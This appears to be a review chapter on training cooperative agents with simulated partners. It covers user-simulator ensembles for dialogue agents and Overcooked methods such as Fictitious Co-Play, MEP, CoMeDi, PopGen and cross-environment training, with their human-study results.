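Training with all four simulators worked far better than training with Agenda-Template, RNN-Template or GPT alone, but hardly better than training with Agenda-Retrieval alone. On the held-out simulators, the adaptive agent led the Agenda-Retrieval agent by 2.4 points. The whole lead came from the RNN simulator that generates its own sentences, where the adaptive agent's success rate was 90% and the Agenda-Retrieval agent's was 82%. The two agents tied on one of the other simulators, and the adaptive agent was a point behind on the other. The held-out simulators also closely resembled the training ones, since each shared its agenda rules or its recorded dialogues with at least one of them.

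A further experiment suggests that the choice of simulators mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues left out Agenda-Retrieval and trained the uniform agent with the other three simulators, Agenda-Template, RNN-Template and GPT. This agent succeeded in 55% of dialogues with Agenda-Retrieval, compared with 54% for the agent trained with Agenda-Template alone, so adding RNN-Template and GPT barely helped with Agenda-Retrieval. Adding them raised the average success rate over all seven simulators from 81.4% to 85.4%, while adding Agenda-Retrieval as well raised it to more than 92%.

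Agenda-Retrieval combines rules that cover uncommon requests with sentences from real users, so its simulated users are varied and somewhat realistic. With an ensemble, the developer does not need to know in advance which simulator is best, as long as the ensemble includes a good one. Improving a single simulator can also help an agent with unfamiliar users. When Phan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with their own trained simulator, the agent's average score with nine user models it had not trained with rose from 26.1 to 29.5.

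### The test with people

Five unpaid volunteers with good English tested the MUST agents. Each was given ten goals and tried all of them with every agent, making 50 dialogues per agent. A dialogue counted as a success if the agent understood the goal and supplied everything the user requested. The uniform and adaptive agents each succeeded in 46 dialogues, the merged-simulator agent in 45 and the Agenda-Retrieval agent in 42.

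The ensemble led the best single-simulator agent by 8 points with people, compared with about 1 point across the seven simulators. But 8 points is only four dialogues. Treating all the dialogues as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +21 points for the difference, so the true effect could be zero or much larger than the simulated one. The uncertainty is greater still because ten dialogues with the same volunteer are not fully independent. The GPT and RNN-Template agents did much worse, succeeding in 29 and 17 dialogues, and those differences are hard to attribute to chance. The simulators had also ranked these two agents lowest.

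An earlier human test is another reason for caution. Shi and colleagues had 100 crowd workers try each of their agents and say whether it had solved their problem, with half credit for a partial solution. The Agenda-Retrieval agent scored 90.6% and the RNN-Template agent 78.1%. Liu and colleagues appear to have used the same agents, since the simulator scores match exactly, yet their volunteers recorded success rates of 84% and 34% respectively. Human success rates evidently depend heavily on who the testers are and what they count as success, so the ensemble's 92% cannot be compared with the earlier 90.6%. A study would need about 250 independent dialogues per agent, five times as many as the volunteers held, to detect a true difference between 84% and 92% four times out of five.

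## Fictitious Co-Play: learning to cook with people without human data

The user and the agent in a booking dialogue have fixed roles, but two cooks in one kitchen can each do any part of the work, so they also have to settle who does what and who steps aside. Researchers study this kind of cooperation with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a restaurant kitchen. In 2021, an agent trained only with varied artificial partners played better with people than one trained with a model of human behaviour. An experiment in 2019 had suggested that an agent needs such a model to play well with people.

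### The kitchen and its layouts

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the test. Two players move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example by picking up an onion. Most experiments use five standard layouts:

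- **Cramped Room** is a small shared space in which players easily block each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts the players in separate rooms that share two pots. One room is better placed for filling the pots and the other for serving.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop. Both players can walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but if they choose different directions they collide.
- **Forced Coordination** gives one player the onions and dishes and the other the pots and serving counter, so neither can make a soup alone.
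- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop around a central counter. Players can carry onions all the way round, but passing them over the counter is faster.

In Coordination Ring, neither direction of travel is better, so self-play agents settle on one by chance and get no practice giving way to someone coming towards them.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a choice between two moves. The agent picks the one that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and the pair earn 1 point, the worst possible result.

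### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games on each layout, played by pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and used behaviour cloning to build a model of a human player from each half. One model served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy for testing.

They then compared three agents. The first trained by self-play, the second in a population of three agents that played one another, and the third with the human model. On most layouts, the third agent began with self-play and switched gradually to the human model, because agents that trained with a competent human model from the start often let it do all the work.

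The first two agents scored very well with partners from their own training, but with the human proxy they did much worse than the third agent and struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play.

Sixty people then played with the agents online. Each person met only one kind of agent and played all five layouts. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two on three layouts and about as well as the better of them on the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, with a *p* value of 0.01 against self-play and below 0.01 against the population-trained agent. (A *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good.)

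This analysis excluded 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Real users also test the limits of AI systems, so the weaker result may be closer to what a deployed agent would achieve.

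The failures often involved conventions. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually played as if everyone would move in one particular direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and would wait there for the person to collect a soup while the person was filling the other.

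People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, some agents always took the same route to the serving counter, and people learned to keep out of the way. The human proxy could not adapt, which may explain why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their result. The human model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner encountered a wider range of situations in training, and this range may have helped rather than the model's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent should also have been more robust, yet it did badly. But a population of three may have offered little variety.

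### Why a population can settle on one convention

Even a large population may offer little variety if its members train together. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, point out that when every agent trains against every other, all the agents have the same objective, which works against diversity. They trained two sets of 15 agents on a small competitive game with three winning strategies. In the set where all the agents played one another, some shifted strategy together, while the agents in the other set, which each played only themselves, developed independently.

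Cooperative games also push agents towards uniformity. Suppose 32 agents train together in Coordination Ring, 20 walking clockwise and 12 anticlockwise, and a game succeeds only if both players choose the same direction. With random pairing, a clockwise agent succeeds in 62.5% of its games and an anticlockwise agent in 37.5%. Anticlockwise agents therefore gain by switching, and each switch makes clockwise walking more rewarding for the rest. If they all switch, the whole population follows a single convention despite its size.

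### How Fictitious Co-Play works

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoid this by training the partners separately. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play. They have the same design and settings but different random starting values, and they never meet one another.
2. Keep three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final reward, and one from the end. This makes 96 partners.
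3. Train a new agent with these partners, drawing one at random for each episode. The partners are frozen, so only the new agent learns.

The last step looks for a best response to all 96 partners, the policy π that maximises

(1/96) Σ *J*(π, *b*),

where *J*(π, *b*) is the average reward that π earns with partner *b*.

Agents trained from different random starting values can learn different conventions. If each self-play agent is equally likely to settle on either direction in Coordination Ring, the chance that four agents all choose the same one is 1 in 8. For 32 agents, it is about 1 in 2 billion. The checkpoints provide partners at different skill levels, from those that act at random to experts, and they require no extra training because the first step already produces them.

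The partners are frozen and cannot adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory of the episode so far, so it can respond to what its partner has been doing. For example, it can learn to walk anticlockwise after seeing its partner do so.

### Removing the ingredients

Strouse and colleagues built their own version of the game, with tomatoes in place of onions. To test how much each kind of variety contributed, they trained agents with different partner populations. One population had only the 32 fully trained partners, without early checkpoints. Another kept the early checkpoints and also varied the partners' networks, which differed in width and in whether they had a memory. A third had the varied networks but no early checkpoints.

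The researchers tested the resulting agents with a human proxy, with 60 new self-play agents of varied design and skill, and with new untrained agents. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across all five layouts.

| Training partners | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fictitious Co-Play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| No early checkpoints | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
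| Varied designs added | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Varied designs, no early checkpoints | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the early checkpoints cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Varying the training partners' designs recovered part of that loss, but it added nothing when the checkpoints were present. The last two columns favor the full method because many of the test partners were untrained or half-trained, like those it had trained with. The human proxy is a fairer test, since no agent in the table had trained with a model of human play.

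The number of self-play agents mattered less. With checkpoints included, training with 4 self-play agents led to 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, compared with 10.2 for 16 agents, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128. The 4 agents and their checkpoints, 12 partners of mixed skill in all, prepared the new agent better than 32 experts did.

### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. The study included five kinds of agent:

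- a self-play agent
- an agent from population play, in which 32 agents trained together
- an agent from behavioural cloning play, which is Carroll and colleagues' method of training with a human model
- the Fictitious Co-Play agent
- a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained without early checkpoints.

Each person played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with a different kind of agent in each of those four. After every two games, they rated on a five-point scale which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. People earned 10 cents per delivery, so the average bonus of $6.74 implies about 3.4 deliveries per game.

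The Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries with people than any of the other agents did, and people preferred it to each of them. The table gives the *t* value for each comparison, which is the difference divided by its standard error.

| Fictitious Co-Play against | Deliveries | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | *t* = 12.3, *p* < 0.001 | *t* = 4.9, *p* < 0.001 |
| Population play | *t* = 8.2, *p* < 0.001 | *t* = 2.5, *p* = 0.011 |
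| Behavioural cloning play | *t* = 7.8, *p* < 0.001 | *t* = 2.0, *p* = 0.047 |
| No early checkpoints | *t* = 14.4, *p* < 0.001 | *t* = 3.0, *p* = 0.003 |

Each agent played about 456 games, so Fictitious Co-Play's lead over behavioural cloning play was roughly half a standard deviation of individual game scores, and its lead over self-play was about 0.8 standard deviations. These differences are substantial, and they held with real people who had never played with the agents before.

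The evidence on preferences is weaker. Strouse and colleagues describe a strong preference for their agent over all the others, but the preference over behavioural cloning play is barely significant and would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Preferences also didn't simply follow scores. People significantly preferred the agent trained by behavioural cloning play to the one trained by population play, although the two led to similar numbers of deliveries.

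The agent trained without early checkpoints trailed the full method by at least as much as the self-play agent did. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate analyses, but it suggests that training with 32 expert partners that had different conventions was no better than self-play at preparing an agent to play with people. Less skilled partners seem to have been essential. One possible reason is that people stood still for much of each game, which expert partners rarely do but untrained ones may.

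The agents' movements fit this account. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the others on every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. Where there were two pots, it used them in a ratio of about 55 to 45, close to the human ratio of 57 to 43, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

These results do not show that varied partners are better than realistic ones in general. The behavioural cloning agent's only partner was a single human model, built from half of the five recorded games per layout. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many recordings. A better human model, or several different ones, might have closed the gap. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining diverse partners with human-like ones.

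### Conventions or unfamiliar situations

Varied partners may help an agent in two ways. They expose it to different conventions, and they lead it into situations it would never reach with a copy of itself. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried to separate these effects. They trained ten self-play agents on each layout and paired them with one another. They also trained a second group by self-play, but started its episodes from situations that had arisen when different agents in that group were paired. The second group therefore practised in unfamiliar situations without training with an unfamiliar partner.

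| Layout | Ordinary agent with its own copy | Ordinary agents paired with each other | Agents with varied starts paired with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

On the first two layouts, ordinary agents lost almost no points when paired with strangers. On the other three, training from varied starting situations recovered most of the lost points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination. Their result supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, and it may be why clumsy partners were so useful in Fictitious Co-Play.

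Conventions still matter in Coordination Ring, where the agents with varied starts scored 269 when paired with copies of themselves, 71 points more than when paired with one another. All these tests paired agents with agents, so they do not show how much of the gain would carry over to people.

Gessler and colleagues then designed six harder layouts where players must share information, for example because only one of them can see which soup to cook. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged between 1 and 46 points when paired with independently trained agents of the same kind, while self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with their own copies on the layouts with a reported score. The Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with a fairly small partner population, and a larger one might have raised their scores. But some of these layouts require players to work out a new signal together, and frozen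 partners cannot do this with the learner.

### What the partners have in common

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximise the game's score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-play partners therefore learn to cook only onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the plan. Including half-trained checkpoints as partners does not help, because they also cook onion soup, only less competently.

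Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) argue in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training without human data will not be enough for tasks that depend on the particular ways people fall short of ideal play. Their experiments also show that human data is hard to use well. In tests with simulated people, agents trained with a simple behaviour-cloned model did even worse than self-play agents. Agents did best when the human model started as a skilled self-play agent and then learned from human recordings, so that the scarce data could be used to learn human mistakes instead of the basics of cooking.

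The human study also gave people little time with each partner. Games lasted 300 steps, and nobody played with the same kind of agent twice on the same layout. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a study with four-minute games of 2,400 steps, a length chosen partly to show more clearly how agents adapt during a game. Over a longer partnership, people might learn to work around a self-play agent's habits, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' study, which could shrink Fictitious Co-Play's advantage. That advantage could also grow if the Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps learning about its partner during the game.

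Overcooked has only two players. With three, the agent would have to work with pairs of partners, and 96 partners form 4,560 pairs. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of partners even with two players.

A deeper problem is that the partners' conventions differ only by chance. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how differently eight partners in a Fictitious Co-Play population act in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. The score varied by kitchen, from 0.24 in Asymmetric Advantages to 0.38 in Coordination Ring. Rare strategies are easy to miss. If self-play arrives at a strategy in 1% of runs, 32 runs have a 72% chance of missing it, and if self-play never arrives at it, more runs will not help.

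## Partner populations built to differ: entropy bonuses and generated partners

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the differences between partners to chance. A developer can instead reward partners for differing from each other, as Zhao, Song and colleagues did in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021). Their method, MEP, needs a mathematical measure of difference, but the obvious measures can reward differences that no human partner would notice.

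### A reward for rare actions

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues first average the policies of all *n* partners:

π̄(*a*|*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ πᵢ(*a*|*s*),

where πᵢ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that partner *i* takes action *a* in situation *s*. The population entropy is the entropy of this average policy:

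*H*(π̄) = −Σ π̄(*a*|*s*) ln π̄(*a*|*s*), summed over the actions.

Each partner trains by self-play with a reward of *R* − α ln π̄(*a*|*s*) at each step, where *R* is the game's own reward, α is the weight of the bonus, and π̄(*a*|*s*) is the population's average probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The bonus is larger for actions that are rarer in the population.

Zhao and colleagues also considered comparing every pair of partners, but that takes more computation, and their pairwise measure becomes infinite when one partner always takes an action that another never takes. Population entropy has an upper limit, which keeps the bonus from outweighing the game's reward.

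Suppose two partners in Coordination Ring can walk clockwise or anticlockwise. The last two columns of the table split the population entropy into randomness within each partner and disagreement between partners, following *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026).

| Chance that A walks clockwise | Chance that B walks clockwise | Population entropy | Randomness within partners | Disagreement between partners |
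|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, an anticlockwise step earns a bonus of 2.30α and a clockwise step only 0.11α, which encourages the partners to walk anticlockwise more often. The other three rows have the same entropy, even though the partners in the last row have no convention and toss a coin. The bonus therefore cannot distinguish a population with two conventions from one that acts at random.

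Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that a large bonus produces random behaviour. Overcooked has six actions, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 6, or about 1.792. In Counter Circuit, their five partners reached 1.791 when α was 0.04 or 0.05. If each partner always took a different action, the entropy would be only ln 5, or about 1.609, so some of it must have come from partners acting randomly. The researchers chose an α of 0.01 on most layouts, which had little effect. Compared with no bonus, it raised the entropy from 0.99 to 1.15 in Counter Circuit and lowered it from 0.88 to 0.84 in Coordination Ring.

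### Practising with the hardest partners

For each of the five partners, Zhao and colleagues kept a beginner, an intermediate and a best version, which made 15 in all. The final agent then trained with these frozen partners and met the difficult ones more often, much as in AlphaStar's league. The algorithm ranks the partners from 1, for the one with which the agent scores highest, to 15, for the one with which it scores lowest. It chooses partner *i* with probability

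rankᵢ^β / Σ rankⱼ^β.

With β = 3, the value used in the experiments, the hardest partner gets 23% of the training games and the easiest gets fewer than one in 10,000.

Unlike a competitive opponent, which is usually hard to beat because it plays well, a cooperative partner may be hard to work with because it plays badly. The five beginners are probably the most difficult partners, in which case they take up 79% of the training games. Practice with clumsy partners was valuable in Fictitious Co-Play, but giving them this many games leaves less time to learn the conventions of skilled partners.

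Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's expected score with a new partner. If a person's probability of taking each action always stays within a fraction ε of some training partner's, the agent's expected score with that person over *T* steps is at least (1 − ε)^*T* times its expected score with its worst training partner. For a game of 400 steps and an ε of 1%, the bound is only 1.8% of that worst score. People differ from trained agents by far more than 1%, so only experiments can show whether the method works with people.

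When paired with a human proxy, MEP scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play on all five standard layouts, with half as many self-play agents. Removing either the entropy bonus or the prioritised choice of partners lowered the score. In a test with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, MEP had the highest average score of the methods compared, about equal to that of two people playing together. In Coordination Ring, the agent delivered soup in either direction, depending on where the person stood. This test is weaker evidence than Strouse and colleagues' study with people, because Zhao and colleagues give no number of participants or significance test, and they took the human scores for two of the rival methods from Carroll and colleagues' earlier study.

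### Mixed partners and agents that switch style

In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) start from an MEP population and create a new partner for each round of training by averaging several policies with random weights. They mix only policies of similar skill, because mixing experts with beginners produced less variety. They also train a classifier that labels a partner's skill as low, medium or high based on earlier games, and the agent uses this label when choosing its actions.

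PECAN scored higher than MEP with a human proxy on all five layouts. When fifteen people played with the agents, PECAN again had the higher average score, and the players preferred it and rated it as more adaptive. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, PECAN took 57% of its soups from one pot and 43% from the other, while the MEP agent took 89% from one pot. The sample was small, and the study reused scores from earlier experiments for the other methods.

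Averaging partners can produce behaviour that is statistically new but rare in people. If one partner always walks clockwise and another always anticlockwise, a 70–30 mixture of the two chooses a direction afresh at every step, so it repeatedly turns back.

Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, vary their partners in both skill and play style. They measure an agent's skill by its score with its own copy. They treat two agents as sharing a play style if the two score about as well together as each does with its own copy. To vary style, they train 16 self-play partners with a bonus for disagreement only (the last column of the table above). To vary skill, they add early checkpoints, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

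The HiPT agent has two levels. The lower level learns four to six ways of playing, depending on the layout, and the upper level chooses one of them every 20 to 40 steps. The upper level gets an extra reward for choices that change the lower level's behaviour. Without this reward, HiPT's score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from 48 to 21.

In a study with 72 people, HiPT scored on average 19 points per game more than Fictitious Co-Play, or almost one extra soup, and 64 more than an agent trained with a human model (*p* < 0.001 for both). People preferred HiPT to both agents. HiPT also did best with the human proxy and with new self-play agents. Loo and colleagues trained the Fictitious Co-Play agent with the same varied partners, so a wider range of partners does not explain HiPT's lead over it. The lead may come from the two-level design, or partly from extra training rewards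 that the paper describes only for HiPT, such as 3 points for picking up an onion.

### Differences that do not matter

The main objection to these bonuses is that they measure actions instead of strategies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. Their actions differ at many steps, so the pairs score as very different on a statistical measure. Yet a cook from one pair could join the other without trouble, and an agent that can work with one pair can work with the other.

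Sarkar and colleagues therefore measure cross-play, the score that separately trained agents earn together. Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time, training each to score well with its own copy and badly with the most compatible existing partner. Suppose a new partner scores 200 with its copy and 195 with that existing partner, and 10% of future partners play like the new one. Adding it is guaranteed to raise the average score of the population's best match by only 0.1 × (200 − 195) = 0.5 points. If it scored 20 with the existing partner instead, the guaranteed gain would be 18 points.

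Low cross-play scores can also come from sabotage. For example, a partner may learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start of a game, where its own copy would pick it up. If nobody does, the partner detects that it isn't playing with its copy and sabotages the game. Its low cross-play score then makes it look as if it follows a new convention, even if it cooks in the usual way, and an agent gains nothing from training with it. CoMeDi discourages this with mixed-play, in which a game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches without warning to self-play, where sabotage lowers the score. In a study with people playing Overcooked, CoMeDi did significantly better than self-play and a statistical-diversity method in both scores and people's opinions.

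Simulated partners can also be too competent to represent people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* argues that a population should include partners whose preferences lower the score, such as a cook who uses only tomatoes. CoMeDi would tend to exclude such a cook because it rewards every partner for scoring well when paired with a copy of itself.

Another remedy is to generate partners from examples of play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to summarise a player's style as a short list of numbers, and another to play in the style those numbers represent. Choosing new numbers produces new partners, including some whose styles fall between those in the examples. With a little human data, the developer can concentrate on numbers that produce humanlike play.

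Liang and colleagues tested this method, GAMMA, with people. It improved on Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi even when it learned only from those methods' own simulated partners. They also found that training on human data worked better than training on simulated populations, especially on a more complex layout. Strouse and colleagues had found that training without human data worked better. Which approach works better therefore seems to depend on the task and on how well the developer uses the human data.

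Partners can also differ in ways based on known human limits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) varies partners' perception and movement according to research on human physiology. The partners behaved similarly to real players but varied less. In tests with other agents, agents trained with these partners performed as well as those trained with the strongest rival methods. The study with people has not yet been done.

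### PopGen: partners from written descriptions

PopGen, a system by Teiletche and colleagues, defines the differences between partners in words. It gives a language model a description of a game and asks for different ways to play it. One suggestion for Overcooked was an "onion-to-pot master". The model states a probability with each suggestion, which encourages it to include less typical ones. It produces about twice as many suggestions as needed, and a second request merges them and keeps the best.

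To measure diversity, the researchers turn each description into a vector of length 1, so that similar descriptions have vectors pointing in similar directions. The diversity of *K* descriptions is the average distance between their vectors:

*D* = [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] Σ √(2(1 − *c*ₖₗ)),

where *c*ₖₗ is the cosine of the angle between vectors *k* and *l*, and the sum runs over all pairs. Identical descriptions give 0. Sets of 30 PopGen descriptions averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 when the model wrote each description without seeing the others. The added variety made the descriptions slightly less plausible. A language model that graded their realism, relevance and precision gave PopGen's descriptions 12.7 out of 15 and the independent ones 14.5.

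A language model then turns each description into a short program that chooses the partner's actions. The program plays trial games, and a model that can read images judges whether the play matches the description. If the play rarely matches, another model suggests corrections and the first model rewrites the program, up to five attempts in total. In games from new starting positions, the final programs followed their descriptions 66% of the time on average, up from 57% for the first attempts.

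Teiletche and colleagues tested the effect of population size by training Overcooked agents with one to eight different PopGen partners. They filled the remaining places with duplicates so that every agent trained with eight partners for the same amount of time. Diversity rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Worst-case reward, an agent's score with its worst test partner, was about zero with one or two different partners and rose to as much as 39, on average, with three or more. Adding a fourth partner raised the average score by 34%, and further partners added little. Because the amount of training stayed the same, this is good evidence that variety itself helps agents work with unfamiliar artificial partners.

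The main comparison used populations built from four partners. The Fictitious Co-Play population also included two earlier checkpoints of each partner. The tests covered four games, each with four hand-written programs as partners and no human players or human proxies. The table shows the results for Overcooked, where agents also earned points for intermediate tasks such as filling a pot.

| Training partners | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
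|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 |
| MEP | 34 | 2 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |

The agent trained with PopGen partners also had the highest average and worst-case rewards in the other three games. It switched roles to suit its partner, cooking when the partner served and serving when the partner cooked. Agents trained with the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations never put an onion in a pot during the tests.

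Those agents had trained with weak self-play partners. All 20 partners that the researchers examined mostly fetched onions and filled pots, and almost never served a soup. PopGen's language model could write a program for serving soup without discovering the task by trial and error. PopGen's advantage in Overcooked may therefore come partly from having partners that could carry out the whole recipe. The Fictitious Co-Play population was also much smaller than the original.

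In a second game, two players score by meeting at one of four landmarks. Each group of four self-play partners covered 2.8 landmarks on average. Teiletche and colleagues call this a collapse, but chance explains the shortfall, since four partners that each chose a landmark at random would cover 2.7 on average. The original Fictitious Co-Play used 32 partners. If each chose independently at random, the probability of leaving any landmark uncovered would be about 1 in 2,500.

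The choice of test partners may also favour PopGen. One of them only fetches onions and loads the pot, much like the "onion-to-pot master". The language model never saw the descriptions of the test partners, but the generated partners and the test partners are all programs with simple, fixed roles. People, by contrast, change roles during a game and make mistakes.

Even so, CoMeDi did better than PopGen with two of the four Overcooked test partners, both of which serve soup but never load onions. It scored 141 and 112 with them, while PopGen scored 53 with each. PopGen's worst-case reward in Overcooked also varied widely between training runs, with an average of 31 and a standard deviation of 45, so some runs still produced an agent that failed with at least one partner. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with people can show whether PopGen improves cooperation with them.

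### ScaPT: larger populations in less memory

Training many separate partners takes a lot of memory. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces memory use with ScaPT, in which the partners share most of one neural network and each has only a small decision module of its own. When one module takes an action, training lowers the value that the other modules give to that action in the same situation. Without this adjustment, the partners soon all acted alike. Making the adjustment ten times stronger did not increase variety further and made the partners play worse.

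Hui and colleagues tested ScaPT in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use limited hints to play the cards in order. The maximum score is 25. They paired each trained agent with 40 agents from four standard self-play methods and used no people or human proxies. They also ran MEP on the shared network to compare populations of equal size. The table gives average scores for five-player games.

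| Partners in training | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

Larger populations helped at first, but both methods did worse with 15 partners than with 8. The decline is uncertain because Hui and colleagues trained only four agents for each setting and the agents' scores varied. ScaPT's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. On a server with 128 gigabytes of main memory, ordinary MEP could fit only one partner in the five-player game and scored 6.7. In two-player games, when each method had five partners, ScaPT and MEP on the shared network scored almost the same, 16.0 and 15.6.

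The two-player experiment also shows how much a result can depend on the test partners. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which does not use a population, had the highest average score of any method in the comparison when paired with agents trained separately by the same method (23.8), but the lowest when paired with the 40 self-play agents (3.8).

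## Varying the environment as well as the partner

Most Overcooked agents are tested in the same kitchen where they trained, and a new kitchen means training a new set of partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent only with copies of itself, changing the kitchen almost every game. They expected it to learn general habits, such as keeping out of a partner's way, that would also work with unfamiliar partners.

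McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) had earlier measured the effects of the two kinds of variety separately in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 generated levels of four games, including Overcooked and a simplified Capture the Flag. In all four games, agents trained on more levels did better on 100 new levels, though some did slightly worse on the levels they had trained on. Training with more varied partners helped in only some of the games. The study did not test the agents with people.

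### Why a local convention stops paying

Fictitious Co-Play keeps the layout fixed and averages over partners. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) averages over layouts instead. If *S*(π, *b*, *m*) is the expected score of policy π with partner *b* in layout *m*, the two methods maximise

Fictitious Co-Play: the average of *S*(π, *b*, *m*) over partners *b*

CEC: the average of *S*(π, π, *m*) over layouts *m*.

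Jha and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, one above and one below. The agents lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. A self-play pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from a pair that settled on the reverse. A Fictitious Co-Play agent can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but this rule stops working if the squares move.

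CEC moves the squares and the starting positions in every episode, so a rule like "red goes up" earns nothing in most episodes, while "take the square my partner isn't heading for" works in all of them. The CEC agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original layout, which they had never seen. A score of 1 means earning the full reward at every step, but a perfect partner would score 0.955 because it would need three steps to reach its square.

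Shuffling the layout removes conventions tied to particular places, but other arbitrary conventions can remain. For example, two copies can always meet at the leftmost square, wherever the squares are. Results from another version of the game hint at this weakness. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares and rewarded the agents for standing on different squares of the same colour, so the pair also had to agree on a colour. CEC's score on the fixed layout fell to 0.404, but still beat the population method's 0.251 and self-play's 0.083.

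### A generator of kitchens

For Overcooked, the generator starts with the walls of one of the five standard layouts, chosen at random, and removes everything else. It then follows these steps:

1. Place an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where players can reach them.
2. Place a second one of each on the remaining wall spaces.
3. Put the players on random free squares, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen.
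4. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half of the time.
5. Start again if the objects are in the same places as in one of the test layouts.

The first and third steps ensure that the players can always make soup. The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens.

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps. Agents from the other three methods trained on the standard layouts, while CEC agents never trained on those layouts in their original form. When the researchers paired agents from different runs of the same method, CEC had the highest average score on the standard layouts. On 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

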